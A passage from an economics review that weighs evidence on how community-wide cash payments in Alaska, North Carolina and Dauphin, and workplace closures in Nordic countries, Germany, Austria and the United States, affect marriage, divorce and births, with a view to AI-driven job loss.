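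The table also isn't adjusted for inflation. The Swedish figures are in 2010 prices, and a dollar bought roughly a quarter less during the trial than it had in 2010. Adjusting for that would lower the three-year predictions by about a quarter.

The predictions also assume that people treat a promised income like money they already have. Cesarini and colleagues found little sign that monthly prizes had different effects from lump sums, but those winners were guaranteed an income for at least ten years. A family that can borrow only at high interest will value later payments much less. At a discount rate of 10%, twenty years of payments are worth $102,000 instead of $196,000, while three years of payments are still worth about $30,000. The divorce prediction for the twenty-year payment is especially doubtful, because a wife would have received only $24,000 of it after two years.

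Finally, the table assumes that Americans respond as Swedes do and that nobody else gets the money. The American estimates imply almost no extra children from either payment. And if men marry after a win because they have become richer than their rivals, paying everyone would have a smaller effect. One hint that relative income matters is that Swedish women who won and later married tended to marry men with higher incomes. Cesarini and colleagues therefore consider their estimates of extra children for male winners a likely upper limit on the effect of a general rise in wealth.

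## Payments to whole communities in Alaska, North Carolina and Manitoba

A payment to everyone in a town does not give a single man the advantage over his rivals that a lottery win does. But it makes his possible partners better off too, so couples waiting until they can afford a home may marry sooner.

Paying everyone can also change how employers and neighbours behave. Employers may have to offer higher wages if workers can afford to refuse a job, and shops may hire more staff if customers have more to spend. A couple may find it easier to separate, or to have a baby at 22, if their friends are doing the same. Forget calls this last effect a "social multiplier" in *The Town with No Poverty* (2011).

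Suppose that cash alone changes the share of people who do something by d points, and that each one-point change in a community moves everyone in it by a further b points. The total change T is then d + bT, which gives

T = d / (1 − b)

If b is 0.3, a direct effect of 1 point grows to about 1.4. A trial that pays scattered families measures only d.

### Alaska's yearly dividend

Since 1982, a state-owned investment fund built on oil revenue has paid a yearly dividend to every Alaska resident, including children. The amount varies, and in 2019 it was $1,606 per person, or $6,424 for a family of four, according to Giving Compass.

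*The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* reports that the share of Alaskans with a job did not change because of the dividend, while the share working part time rose by 1.8 percentage points. One explanation is that some people want to work less, but everyone's extra spending creates jobs nearby. The employment response was more positive in businesses that serve local customers, which fits this explanation.

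In *Economic Incentives Surrounding Fertility*, Yonzan, Timilsina and Kelly (2020) compared births in Alaska around the time the dividend began with births in a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other states that resembled Alaska before 1982. Births rose and the gaps between them became shorter, particularly among women aged 20 to 44. But only one state started a dividend, and oil also paid for jobs and public spending there at about the same time. A comparison with states that had no oil boom cannot separate the effects of the dividend from the effects of those changes.

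Cowan and Douds, in *Examining the Effects of a Universal Cash Transfer on Fertility*, compared payments of different sizes. In a summary that the Irish website Gript quotes, they estimate that two average payments, compared with two of the smallest, raise births by 8%, from 80.0 to 86.5 a year per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44. The increase appeared one and two years after the payments and was largest for first births and among disadvantaged groups. Abortions did not change.

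Neither result shows that women had more children over their lifetimes, because they may only have had them sooner. Earlier births would produce the shorter gaps between births that Yonzan and colleagues found. The size of Cowan and Douds's estimate also suggests a change in timing. Swedish men who won about $140,000 had 14% more children over ten years, so a lasting 8% rise from two bigger dividends would be surprisingly large.

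There is a further complication, because Yonzan and colleagues note that a baby born in the qualifying year receives a dividend too. At the 2019 rate and a discount rate of 2%, eighteen years of a child's dividends are worth

1,606 × (1 − 1.02⁻¹⁸) / 0.02 ≈ $24,100

For parents who spend a child's dividend on the household, it works like a baby bonus paid in instalments. *Three Essays on the Economics of Fertility* (2016) therefore treats the start of the dividend as a change in both income and the cost of a child.

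This is a bigger problem for the 1982 comparison than for Cowan and Douds. When the dividend began, every future baby became eligible for it. But a child conceived after a large payment gets no share of that payment, so a rise in births over the next two years is closer to a pure income effect, unless parents take one large dividend as a sign of more to come. The best evidence from Alaska is therefore that extra cash leads some people to have a baby sooner. Neither study estimates an effect on marriage or divorce.

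### Casino payments to Cherokee families

In the 1990s, researchers were four years into a study of children's mental health in North Carolina when a casino opened on the reservation of the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, and the tribe began paying its members a share of the profits. Equitable Growth's *For kids' future, money does matter* puts the payment at about $4,000 a year for each adult and the families' average income beforehand at $22,145. The study also covered children from outside the tribe, whose families provide a comparison.

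In *How does household income affect child personality traits and behaviors?*, Akee, Copeland and colleagues (2018) found large improvements in adolescents' emotional health and behaviour, especially among those who had started with the most difficulties. Parents' relationships also improved, which the researchers suggest is one reason the children did better. In an earlier version of the paper, Akee, Simeonova and colleagues (2015) also pointed to better parenting, and found that some families moved to better-off areas.

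The Cherokee payments were almost the same size as those in Baby's First Years, where mothers reported no improvement in their relationships. One possible reason for the different results is that the Cherokee payments were permanent. Brookings' *Want kids to behave better* suggests that the payments reduced parents' stress and uncertainty about money. The Cherokee families also had older children, and $4,000 bought more in the 1990s than it did twenty years later.

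The weaker design could also explain the difference. Families weren't randomly assigned to the tribe, and a casino can affect them in ways other than the cheques. Brookings reports no apparent effect on parents' employment, so new casino jobs probably don't account for the results. But the tribe paid out only part of the profits, and better public services funded by the rest could also have helped families.

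A wife who belonged to the tribe received her own payment and would have kept it after a divorce. The lottery studies suggest that this kind of money is the most likely to end a marriage. The improvement in relationships doesn't rule out more divorces, since some of the unhappiest couples may have parted. The main findings of Akee and colleagues don't include estimates for marriages, divorces or births, so they are evidence about the quality of family life but not about how many families formed or broke up.

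### Dauphin, where every family could enrol

Manitoba's experiment in the 1970s included Dauphin, a farming town of about 12,000 people, including the surrounding district. Every family there could join for three years. Calnitsky and Latner (2014) say no other rich country has tested a guaranteed income on an entire town.

Dauphin's guarantee paid a family of four with no other income about C$19,500 a year in 2014 dollars, and the payment fell by 50 cents for each dollar the family earned. Calnitsky and Gonalons Pons (2020) point out that a universal income combined with higher taxes can leave every family with the same final income as such a guarantee. But far fewer people get a cheque under a guarantee. Only about a third of Dauphin's families qualified at any one time, many of them for small amounts. Forget compares the guarantee to fire insurance, which is worth having even if the house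 never burns down. Because the town depended on harvests, many families could not know whether they would need it.

The designers tried not to reward separation. Calnitsky (2016), in *When Poverty Disappears*, reports that a single person's guarantee was 38% of the amount for a family of four, and a childless couple's was 71%. If a childless couple with no earnings separated, they would therefore receive 76% of the family-of-four amount between them. That was about C$1,000 a year more than before, which would cover little of the cost of a second home.

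Calnitsky also found signs that Dauphin changed as a community. The share of people in the labour market fell by 11.3 percentage points, and nearly 30% of that fall came from living in a town where everyone was eligible. In the formula above, this gives a direct effect of about 8 points and a b of about 0.3. The estimate needs some caution because it relies on files digitised by the original researchers, and Riddell and Riddell found serious gaps in the Winnipeg files. Local firms also began to offer much higher wages, while wages in comparison towns changed little.

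Recipients felt little stigma, and even people who disapproved of welfare were willing to take the money. Bishop argues that a family might see a government cheque as a sign of the husband's failure. That seems less likely when the payment is open to the whole town.

### Births and break-ups in Dauphin

The experiment ended without any analysis of Dauphin. Decades later, Forget used Manitoba's health insurance records to identify people who had lived in Dauphin continuously from 1974 to 1978. She matched each by age, sex and family type with three people from elsewhere in rural and small-town Manitoba. The table shows how many of the women had children before they turned 25.

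| Women born | Age in 1974 | Had a child by 25: Dauphin | Had a child by 25: comparison | Children by 25: Dauphin | Children by 25: comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946–1952 | 22–28 | 69.6% | 69.8% | 1.20 | 1.24 |
| 1953–1959 | 15–21 | 54.7% | 54.5% | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 1960–1966 | 8–14 | 46.8% | 48.6% | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 1967–1974 | 0–7 | 45.0% | 51.1% | 0.66 | 0.82 |

The second row is the most useful because those women were in their late teens and early twenties while the town had the guarantee. They had no more children than the comparison women. But the test is weak, because a 10% rise in early births among the third of families who qualified would have raised the whole town's average by only about 0.03 children. The second row shows a gap of that size in the other direction, and it was not statistically significant. The figures also leave out births after 25, when many couples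 have their second or third child.

Only the last row shows a significant difference, and the women in that row were small children when the payments began. Evelyn Forget doubts that the guarantee caused the difference. Dauphin had more people of Ukrainian descent than the comparison towns, and attitudes to birth control may have been changing at a different pace there.

Green (2021), in *A Reanalysis of 'The Town with No Poverty'*, found a similar problem in Forget's best-known result, an 8.5% fall in hospital stays relative to the comparison group. Dauphin's hospital use had been falling towards the comparison group's level before the payments began, and it kept falling for years after they stopped. Once Green allowed for that trend, hospital use was about 5% higher during the experiment than it would otherwise have been. The comparison towns resembled Dauphin in income and employment,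 but they would not necessarily have changed in the same way. A separate trend in Dauphin could either hide a real effect on births or create a false one.

Forget found no rise in family break-ups either, but she doubted the records, which changed only when someone reported a separation or a doctor's office updated a file.

Calnitsky had better data, from interviews with couples in Dauphin and control couples elsewhere in Manitoba. Dauphin couples seemed slightly more likely to separate early in the experiment, before most of the money had been paid, but the difference could easily be due to chance. More than a quarter of the couples in each group dropped out, so some separations probably went unrecorded.

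A survey of wives suggests that the money affected happy and unhappy couples differently. Compared with similar control couples, talk of divorce rose by 0.71 points on a four-point scale among couples who had disagreed most about money at the start, and fell by 0.12 points among those who had disagreed little. Both changes were statistically significant, and they resemble the Swedish finding that a wife's lottery win raised early divorce mainly in poorly matched couples. But the survey includes only couples who stayed together long enough for both spouses to answer twice, and talking about divorce is much more common than getting one.

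Wives in Dauphin also reported less disagreement about money, by 0.24 points on a five-point scale, and fewer disputes about their husbands' habits, such as drinking. Police recorded 44% fewer violent crimes in the payment years than in other years, and most such crimes were assaults within families. Calnitsky suggests that less financial stress led to less violence. The fall remained significant in comparisons with other prairie towns, although these comparisons can't separate the effect of the money from that of any other change in Dauphin in those years.

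The evidence on power within marriage is less consistent. Calnitsky's dissertation found no significant change in who made decisions. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty in the Family*, Gonalons-Pons and Calnitsky (2022) report that some measures of wives' bargaining power increased and confirm that separations overall did not increase. Because the result on bargaining power depends on the measure and the method, it is weak support for the idea that a guaranteed income makes marriages more equal.

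### How close these payments come to a universal income

Few people in the three programmes received as much as they would from a universal income of $1,000 a month, which comes to $24,000 a year for a couple. A childless couple in Alaska received about $3,200 in 2019, and a Cherokee couple about $8,000 if both belonged to the tribe. Dauphin's guarantee was generous for a family with no earnings, but it lasted only three years.

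The programmes also provide little evidence about people who lose their jobs against their will. Employment held steady in Alaska and among the Cherokee parents. In Dauphin, people who stopped working usually said they were ill, studying, caring for someone or unable to find steady work. Most had some choice, and wages in the town were rising. After widespread layoffs, employers would have little reason to raise pay.

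None of the studies measured whether more people married when their possible partners had extra money too. The nearest evidence is that the share of women living alone grew slightly faster in Dauphin than elsewhere between the 1971 and 1976 Canadian censuses. The payments began only about eighteen months before the 1976 census, so most of that growth may have come earlier.

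## Divorce after a layoff

People in most of the cash studies could keep their jobs, while people in the layoff studies had lost theirs, and benefits usually replaced only part of their pay.

Workplace closures give the most reliable estimates, because everyone loses their job whatever their character. The estimates can still be biased, because workers with good prospects may see a closure coming and leave early, and failing firms may cluster in areas where divorce is already common.

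### Closures in Norway and Sweden

*Plant Closure and Marital Dissolution* (2007) followed more than 80,000 Norwegian couples who were married in 1995. Rege, Telle and Votruba compared husbands whose workplaces lost more than 90% of their staff by 2000 with husbands whose workplaces had not shrunk. They classified each man by where he worked in 1995, so men who left before their workplace closed still counted, and they compared couples within the same neighbourhood. By 2003, the marriages of men from closed workplaces were 11% more likely to have ended. Since about 7% of all the couples divorced, this is about 8 extra divorces per 1,000 couples over eight years.

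The raw gap was smaller, at 7.2% against 6.9%. The larger estimate appears only after adjustment for many characteristics, including age, income, children and industry. Two checks support the larger estimate. Closures did not predict divorces in the year before the closures began, and workplaces that later closed did not already employ more divorced people.

The closures also seem to have done more than bring divorces forward by a year or two, since the gap grew from 5 per 1,000 in 2000 to 8 in 2003 and was still 8 in 2005.

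*Lost jobs, broken marriages* (Eliason, 2012) followed Swedish couples for 12 years. The risk of divorce was 13% higher when the husband lost his job, according to the abstract as quoted on the blog Urban Demographics. The estimate for wives was almost the same size but not statistically significant. An earlier working paper with the same title (Eliason, 2004) compares each person who lost a job when their workplace closed in 1987 with the five most similar people who did not. After 13 years, divorce was 9% more common among the husbands who had lost jobs and 22% more common among the wives who had. If the baseline divorce rate in the 2012 article was similar to the working paper's, a 13% increase would mean 15 to 20 extra divorces per 1,000 couples.

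### Extra divorces per 1,000 couples

The Nordic registers cover whole populations but don't record why each person left a job. Three smaller studies use surveys that recorded the reason. *Job Displacement, Disability, and Divorce* (Charles and Stephens, 2004) covers 2,290 American couples. *When It Rains, It Pours* (Banzhaf, 2014) covers about 32,000 more recent American couples, and *Unlucky at work, unlucky in love* (Keldenich and Luecke, 2020) covers about 13,400 couples in Germany.

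| Country and years | Job loss | Period | Divorces per 1,000 couples without it | Extra divorces per 1,000 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, 1995–2003 | Husband's workplace closed | 8 years | 70 | +8 | +4 to +12 |
| Norway, 1995–2003 | Wife's workplace closed | 8 years | 70 | −4 | −9 to +1 |
| Sweden, 1987–1999 | Husband's workplace closed | 13 years | 145 | +13 | +1 to +26 |
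| Sweden, 1987–1999 | Wife's workplace closed | 13 years | 155 | +34 | +24 to +48 |
| Germany, 1984–2015 | Husband's workplace closed | 1 year | 7 | +4 | −0.5 to +11 |
| United States, 1985–1993 | Husband's workplace closed | 1 year | 23 | −7 | −16 to +11 |
| United States, 2001–2012 | Husband's employer failed, changed hands or lacked work | 1 year | 16 | +9 | +3 to +19 |
| Germany, 1984–2015 | Employer dismissed husband | 1 year | 7 | +5 | +2 to +10 |
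| United States, 1985–1993 | Employer laid off or fired husband | 1 year | 23 | +23 | +8 to +44 |

The Swedish rows come from the working paper. The 1985–1993 figures cover the first three years after the job loss. They are rough conversions from statistical coefficients, assuming that 2.3% of couples divorced in a normal year. The last two rows are weaker evidence of cause and effect because the employer chose whom to dismiss.

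In Germany, couples were 54% more likely to break up after a workplace closure, but few couples split up in a normal year, so this meant only about 4 more break-ups per 1,000 couples. In the United States, about 95% of couples stayed together in any one year even after a layoff or dismissal.

Banzhaf's estimate of 9 extra divorces a year is still far above Norway's average of one a year. The Norwegian figure covers only couples married for at least three years, and it includes men who moved straight to another job, which dilutes the effect. The American survey followed couples for about two and a half years on average, when the effect is probably strongest. American benefits are also less generous than Norway's.

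The most recent divorces in these data are from around 2015, and the main estimates do not separate office workers from others. Of the Swedish husbands who lost jobs, 43% worked in manufacturing and 13% in finance, insurance and real estate.

### Whether only husbands' jobs matter

In Norway, divorce did not rise when the wife's workplace closed. The confidence interval excludes an increase as large as the one that followed the closure of the husband's workplace, and the difference between the two effects is statistically significant.

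In the Swedish article, the estimated effects for husbands and wives were nearly equal. Only the effect for husbands was statistically significant, because the estimate for wives was less precise. This difference in significance does not show that the effects themselves differ.

The working paper's intervals look too narrow, so it may be only weak evidence that wives' jobs matter more than husbands'. Only about 1,450 wives in the sample had lost jobs, so ordinary sampling error would give an interval of roughly 12 to 56 extra divorces per 1,000. The interval for husbands would be about 6 fewer to 32 more. Eliason suggests that a wife's job may matter in Sweden because most wives worked and people expected women to support themselves.

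Banzhaf also found a statistically significant effect only for husbands' layoffs. But the difference between husbands and wives could be due to chance, and her data are consistent with an effect for wives as large as her estimate for husbands. Many office workers are women, so a forecast about AI should not assume that a wife's layoff has no effect on her marriage.

### Layoffs, closings and disability

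Charles and Stephens found that divorce roughly doubled in the first three years after an employer laid off or fired the husband, but didn't change significantly after a plant closing or after either spouse became disabled. Yet five years later, disabled husbands earned 24% less than before, while husbands who had lost a job earned 7% less. If couples divorced because of lost income, disability should have ended more marriages than layoffs did.

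Researchers concluded that a dismissal gives a wife new information about her husband. She may suspect that he lost the job because he is irresponsible or bad-tempered, and decide that he would also be a poor father. She can't infer this from a job loss caused by his workplace closing.

This argument depends on closings and disability having little effect on divorce, and there is too little data to show that. The interval for closings includes increases much larger than Norway's. The interval for a husband's disability runs from about 6 fewer divorces per 1,000 a year to 20 more, and the difference between layoffs and disability could be due to chance.

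Some traits, such as laziness or being easily bored, may make a man more likely both to lose his job and to divorce. Rege and colleagues point out that this would produce the same pattern even if layoffs did no harm to marriages. Charles and Stephens had already argued that such a trait should raise the risk of divorce in every year, whereas they saw a rise only soon after the layoff. Their argument works for fixed traits, but a worsening drinking problem could lead a man to lose both his job and his marriage within the same two years.

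Keldenich and Luecke cite British research in which dismissals clearly raised the risk of separation, while redundancies had smaller effects that were often not statistically significant. In their own German data, the risk was 74% higher after a dismissal and 54% higher after a closure, but the gap between those two figures could easily be due to chance.

### Couples in which the wife earns well

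Banzhaf counted only job losses that workers blamed on a bankruptcy, a sale or a lack of business, and left out couples in which an employer had fired or laid off either spouse. She found a statistically significant rise in divorce only when the husband had earned between about a third and two thirds of the couple's income. This result is weak, because the estimates were nearly as large for husbands who had earned less than a third and for sole earners, and because the rise was no longer significant when she allowed for unmeasured differences between couples.

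Her finding about wives' earnings is more robust. The more the wife earned, the more a husband's job loss raised the risk of divorce, and this held for job losses caused by bankruptcies and sales alone. So few husbands lost jobs that way that she could no longer detect an overall effect of job loss on divorce.

Banzhaf thinks this may be because couples dislike it when the wife earns more than the husband. The independence effect explains the pattern just as well, since Erin's own pay determines whether she can afford to leave if Mark loses his job.

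The Norwegian study found the opposite about which marriages are most at risk. Among couples in which the husband earned at least 25% more than his wife, a closure led to 11 extra divorces per 1,000. These couples made up four fifths of the sample, so the overall average of 8 implies little or no increase among the rest.

### Husbands without full-time work

*Money, Work, and Marital Stability* (Killewald, 2016) compared American couples by how much each spouse worked, whether or not a layoff was the reason. Among couples who married after 1975, those in which the husband did not work full time were more likely to divorce. Their yearly risk was 3.3%, compared with 2.5% when the husband worked full time, according to the Acton Institute's *A husband's unemployment increases the risk of divorce*.

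This is a correlation, and men without full-time work may be ill, studying or working part time by choice. Some may have stopped working because the marriage was failing. Killewald's study is useful because it separates explanations that most research mixes together. She used the experience of similar women who had divorced to estimate each wife's standard of living after a divorce. Neither this estimate nor the couple's income predicted divorce. She told Time that her data could not show whether the cause was the wife's reaction, the husband's reaction, depression or the judgement of friends and family.

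### After the husband finds a new job

The risk of a break-up seems to stay higher for a while even after a husband finds work again. In Germany, husbands who had lost or left a job and not found another had a 68% higher risk of marital break-up than men who had stayed employed. The risk was 40% higher for those who had found a new job, though the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. It was 69% higher after the first year in the new job and 23% higher after three or more years.

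Most of the jobs in those figures did not end through closure or dismissal, and some men had probably resigned. Among re-employed men, the risk was 79% higher if an employer had dismissed them. It was 64% higher if their workplace had closed, but that estimate is only borderline significant. So the evidence that the risk stays higher after men find new work is stronger for dismissals than for closures.

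Banzhaf's results are more encouraging. The risk of divorce grew with each month a husband was out of work, with little sign of an increase among men who quickly found another job. But men who take longer to find work may differ in other ways from those who find it quickly, so faster rehiring might save fewer marriages than her estimates imply.

### Money, prospects, stress and status

**Lost income** explains less of the effect on divorce than one might expect. Norwegian husbands whose workplaces had closed earned about 5% less in 2003 than comparable men. Adjusting for later earnings hardly changed the effect on divorce, and couples who divorced had not lost more income than couples who stayed together. These tests are limited because divorce can itself change how much a man earns, and an average loss of 5% cannot show what would happen to couples who permanently lost half their income.

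Other results suggest that money may play some part. Keldenich and Luecke found that changes in wages and working hours seemed to explain part of the risk of divorce after a man started a new job. In Sweden, the couples who lost jobs in 1987 had almost the same income as other couples at first. They fell behind in the severe recession of the early 1990s, when their divorces rose again. Many of them had probably lost a second job by then, so lower income may not fully explain the rise.

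Closures led to extra divorces even in Norway and Sweden, which had generous benefits. A government that replaced most of the pay people lost to AI might prevent some divorces, but probably not all.

A layoff can be a **signal about the partner**, concerning either his character or his future earnings. News about a husband's character cannot explain the effect of a closure, but Banzhaf points out that a closure can reveal that he will earn less in future. When AI takes over an occupation, a layoff would reveal a great deal about the worker's prospects but little about the worker's character.

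**Stress** from upheaval at work may explain why divorces rose after some Norwegian workplace closures even though most of the men had not been out of work. At these workplaces, at least nine in ten of the departing staff moved together to the same new employer. Divorces rose by about 9 per 1,000, compared with 7 after ordinary closures. These workplaces may instead have differed in some way that the researchers could not measure, which would also cast doubt on the main estimate.

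Health research supports the idea that the strain reaches both partners. The economist Christina Gathmann reports 110 additional deaths for every 10,000 men who lost their jobs, 40% of them among the men's partners. She found no such effect after women lost their jobs.

**Lost status** best fits the Norwegian pattern, in which only husbands' job losses mattered and the effect was larger when the husband was the main earner. Killewald's results also fit a lasting breadwinner norm, but the Swedish estimates for wives do not. A man's layoff may also harm a marriage more because, as Banzhaf suggests, women may be better at replacing lost pay with useful work at home.

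The evidence does not identify a single cause. The closure studies make it unlikely that divorces rise only because a layoff reveals a husband's faults, or only because the couple has less money. The effects of stress and lost status are harder to separate, and a government payment would do little to restore status.

### When many people lose their jobs at once

Most of the research that Keldenich and Luecke review finds that divorce rates fall or stay the same when unemployment rises, which is surprising if each layoff raises the risk of divorce. They suggest that in a bad economy, living alone also becomes less attractive, some couples cannot afford to divorce, and losing a job reveals less about a person when many others have lost theirs.

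Recessions also affect couples who keep their jobs, and some of them may put off a divorce. A fall in the national divorce rate can therefore hide a rise among people who were laid off. Banzhaf found that a husband's job loss had a somewhat smaller effect on divorce in states with high unemployment, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

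## Births after a layoff

In the simple model of Doepke and colleagues, births rise when a wife loses pay and fall when a husband does. Studies of workplace closures in Finland, Austria and Norway mostly contradict the prediction about wives, but a Danish study of workers who faced Chinese competition partly supports it.

### Finnish couples in a deep recession

*The Effect of Job Displacement on Couples' Fertility Decisions* (Huttunen and Kellokumpu, 2016) compared Finnish couples in which one partner's workplace had closed with similar couples unaffected by closures. For every 100 women who lost their jobs, about three fewer children were born. Men's job losses had no effect on births, although they reduced family income more than women's did.

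Huttunen and Kellokumpu's 2012 working paper of the same title gives a slightly larger estimate of four fewer children. It covers closures between 1991 and 1993, when the women were 20 to 40, and follows the couples for at least 11 years. Family income, including benefits, fell by about 4% after a woman lost her job and 7% after a man lost his.

These figures make it hard to blame the drop in births on lost income. If losing 4% of family income led to three fewer children per 100 couples, losing 7% should lead to about five fewer. The working paper's sample includes about 5,900 men who lost their jobs, which gives a margin of error of roughly two children per 100 couples, so a drop of five would probably have shown up. Losing a job also gives a woman more time, which should have partly offset any effect of lower income. Huttunen and Kellokumpu conclude that women put off having children because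 they feared a baby would make it harder to restart their careers.

In the working paper, the drop was mainly among highly educated women. After 11 years they had about five fewer children per 100 women, although the estimate was less precise by then. Births also fell among women on high wages. Huttunen and Kellokumpu suggest that these women's skills lose value faster during a break from work.

The average woman was 32 when her workplace closed and 43 when the follow-up ended, so most of the missing births were probably forgone rather than postponed. The youngest women still had time to catch up.

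Finland's unemployment rate rose from 3% to 17% in less than four years, and a third of the women who lost their jobs had no work at the end of the following year. Women had good reason to fear they wouldn't be hired, and this fear might reduce births less when jobs are easier to find.

The Finnish result for men may not apply to other countries, where the evidence is mixed. Huttunen and Kellokumpu describe an American study by Jason Lindo in which births rose soon after a husband lost his job and then fell, leaving a small overall drop that was not clearly different from zero. They also report that in a small Austrian sample, men's job losses reduced births almost as much as women's did.

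### White-collar women in Austria

*Clash of Career and Family* (Del Bono, Weber and Winter-Ebmer, 2008) studied Austrian women aged 18 to 35 whose firms closed between 1990 and 1998. The firms had fewer than 200 employees, and each woman had worked at her firm for at least a year. The study excluded women who were pregnant when their firm closed.

Women whose firms closed had 5% to 10% fewer births than similar women whose firms stayed open. The difference was one or two children per 100 women after three years and two to four after six. For comparison, an Austrian reform that doubled parental leave from one year to two raised second births by about 5% over three years.

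Nearly all of the drop was among white-collar and better-paid women. Blue-collar women and the lowest-paid third showed no change. The drop was also larger among women with moderate work experience than among those with very little or a lot, which fits the idea that mid-career is a hard time to start again.

Del Bono and colleagues explain this with a model in which pay rises quickly in the first years of a job and then levels off. A woman who changes employer starts again at the bottom, and after a birth she moves up more slowly. An invented example shows why she might wait to have a baby. Suppose a new job starts at €30,000 a year, and pay rises by €4,000, €3,000, €2,000 and €1,000 over the next four years before levelling off at €40,000. After a birth, each remaining raise takes two years instead of one. The table shows how much pay she loses through these slower raises, not counting pay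 lost while on leave.

| When she has the baby | Job with rising pay | Job that always pays €30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | €15,000 | €0 |
| After two years | €2,500 | €0 |
| After four years | €0 | €0 |

A woman who had already reached €40,000 before her firm closed could have had a baby there without slowing her progress. After the closure, having one straight away costs her €15,000 in the new job, so she has a reason to wait. If only the job with flat pay is available, waiting gains her nothing. Del Bono and colleagues call this incentive to wait the career effect. They also say employers may be less willing to hire a pregnant woman or the mother of a small child, which would be another reason to wait.

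They then tried to separate the effect of losing a job from the effect of being unemployed. Only 36% of the women who lost their jobs were registered as unemployed for even a day in the following year. The researchers compared industries, regions and years in which women spent more or less time unemployed after a closure, and found no sign that unemployment itself reduced births. This test assumes that starting a new job affects births equally across all of them, and the estimates are imprecise. But *Fertility and economic instability* (Del Bono, Weber and Winter-Ebmer, 2015) reached the same conclusion for white-collar women, finding that losing a career job reduced their births whether or not they became unemployed.

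Six years is too short to tell whether the women had fewer children in the end. Births had not caught up by then, and some of the women were nearing 40.

### First and second children in Norway

The most recent evidence comes from *Job loss and births* (Tyagi, Brini and Vignoli, 2026), which examines Norwegian workplace closures from 2005 to 2014 and births up to 2017 among about 159,000 childless couples and 183,000 couples with one child. In about 30,000 couples, one partner's workplace closed. Both partners had been earning in the previous year.

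The table shows the change in a couple's chance of conceiving within three years of a closure. The second column of estimates compares couples in the same third of the income distribution.

| Closure and birth | Effect | Effect at similar income |
|---|---|---|
| Her workplace closed, first child | −1.8 points (−3.7 to +0.1) | −2.2 points (−4.0 to −0.3) |
| His workplace closed, second child | −2.0 points (−3.5 to −0.5) | −1.9 points (−3.3 to −0.4) |

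Without a workplace closure, about 40% of childless couples and 54% of one-child couples conceived within three years, so both effects are relative falls of about 4% to 5%. The closure of the man's workplace had little effect on first births, and the closure of the woman's had little effect on second births.

Income seems to explain almost none of the fall in births after the woman's workplace closes, and less than a tenth of the fall after the man's does. The test is crude because a couple can lose a lot of money and stay in the same third of the income distribution. It also uses only income in the year of the closure, so it misses later losses.

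Other results suggest that money does matter for second births. After the man's workplace closed, second births fell among couples who had been in the bottom two thirds by income, but not clearly among those in the top third. Tyagi and colleagues suggest that better-off couples can cope with the uncertainty. They also found that the fall was statistically significant only from 2010, after the financial crisis, and treat this as evidence that uncertainty about the future discourages births. This evidence is weak because the effect was only slightly larger than before the crisis.

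The fall in first births came mostly soon after the closure and was smaller five years later, so many couples had probably postponed a first child. Second births were still lower after five years. Some women may never have had a second child as a result, but many were young enough to have one later.

Many people in the study moved straight to another job, so the effect of being out of work may be larger. Read literally, the published definition of a closure includes only workplaces where more than two thirds of the staff moved together to one new site. This is probably a wording error, since the stated aim was to avoid counting relocations as closures. If it is not, the study mostly measures the effect of reorganisations.

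Tyagi and colleagues also review research from Britain and Germany in which a woman's job loss lowered the chance of a birth by about 4 percentage points and a man's lowered it slightly. Across the closure studies, then, a woman's job loss fairly consistently reduces births, at least for several years.

### Danish women who faced Chinese competition

Keller and Utar (2018) found a different pattern in *Globalization, Gender, and the Family*. They followed about 1.65 million people who had full-time private-sector jobs in Denmark in 1999, and measured how fast Chinese imports grew in each person's industry over the next ten years. They also studied about 10,000 textile and clothing workers. Some worked for firms whose products had been protected by import quotas, which the European Union lifted for China in 2002 and 2005. The rest worked for firms that made other products.

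Exposed men and women lost about the same amount of work at their original employers. The men made up the lost earnings elsewhere, but exposed women in textiles earned about 8% less a year than they otherwise would have. Benefits kept these women's total income from falling.

Compared with exposed men, exposed women had more children, took more parental leave and were more likely to marry. Exposed wives in textiles were also less likely to divorce. Keller and Utar argue that women turned to family life because they had less time left than men to have children. Among textile workers, the gap between women's and men's births was largest for those who were 37 in 1999 and therefore 40 when the first quotas ended. A woman of that age may not have time to both establish herself in a new career and have a baby.

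The study's main result is a difference between women and men, so it is weaker evidence that job loss raises births than it first appears. When Keller and Utar looked at women alone, they found that for most of them, competition had almost no effect on whether they had a baby. Births did rise among some groups, including graduates and women in senior positions. The results by age imply that women exposed to competition had fewer births if they were under about 29 in 1999 and more if they were older.

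Exposure to imports also differs from losing a job. Many exposed women kept their jobs, and some may have had a baby because their prospects at work had worsened.

The follow-up lasted ten years. The extra births to women around 40 probably would not have happened otherwise, since these women could not have waited much longer. For younger women, the data cannot distinguish a change in when they had children from a change in how many they eventually had.

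### Possible reasons for the difference

Age explains part of the disagreement. The Austrian study included nobody over 35, and in Norway the effects seemed strongest when the woman was in her twenties or early thirties, though the estimates are very imprecise. Women of these ages can wait a few years and still have a child. The Finnish results fit less well, because births fell significantly only among women over 27. But that group includes women up to age 40, so births could have fallen among women of 30 and risen among women of 39.

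**Occupation** makes the disagreement harder to explain. After losing a job, highly educated women in Finland and white-collar women in Austria had fewer children, while Danish graduates and professionals had more. In Denmark, office clerks showed no clear response, and women in service jobs had fewer children. Keller and Utar think that senior women responded most because a new senior job would demand the most commitment. The same demands could lead a woman of 30 to delay a baby and a woman of 39 to have one immediately. Their explanation is plausible, but the estimate for professionals is significant only at the 10% level.

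**Leave rules** also differ, and can give a woman without a job a reason to wait.

| Country | Pay during parental leave | Women's births |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | About 75% of the previous year's earnings | Fell |
| Norway | Based on earnings, for parents with recent work | First births fell |
| Austria | €408 a month in 1997 for everyone in the study | Fell among white-collar women |
| Denmark | Same rate as unemployment benefit | Rose compared with men's |

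A Finnish woman who had been out of work for a year could expect a smaller allowance if she had a baby before finding a new job. Tyagi and colleagues say that Norwegian couples may have waited to have a baby for a similar reason. In Denmark, a woman on unemployment benefit would have lost little by moving to parental leave. The Finnish comparison of family incomes does not rule out this financial motive, because it measures a couple's current income, not the leave pay they would get later.

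Another Danish study, by Andersen and Özcan, found that women's job losses slightly raised first births, according to Tyagi and colleagues. The rise was therefore not limited to workers who faced Chinese imports, which supports an explanation specific to Denmark.

The main evidence against this explanation comes from Austria, where every woman in the study qualified for the same monthly leave payment, yet births still fell. However, another Austrian rule may have encouraged women to wait. Parents on leave had the right to return to their previous job, but a woman whose firm had closed had no job to return to. She could regain that protection by finding a new employer before having a baby.

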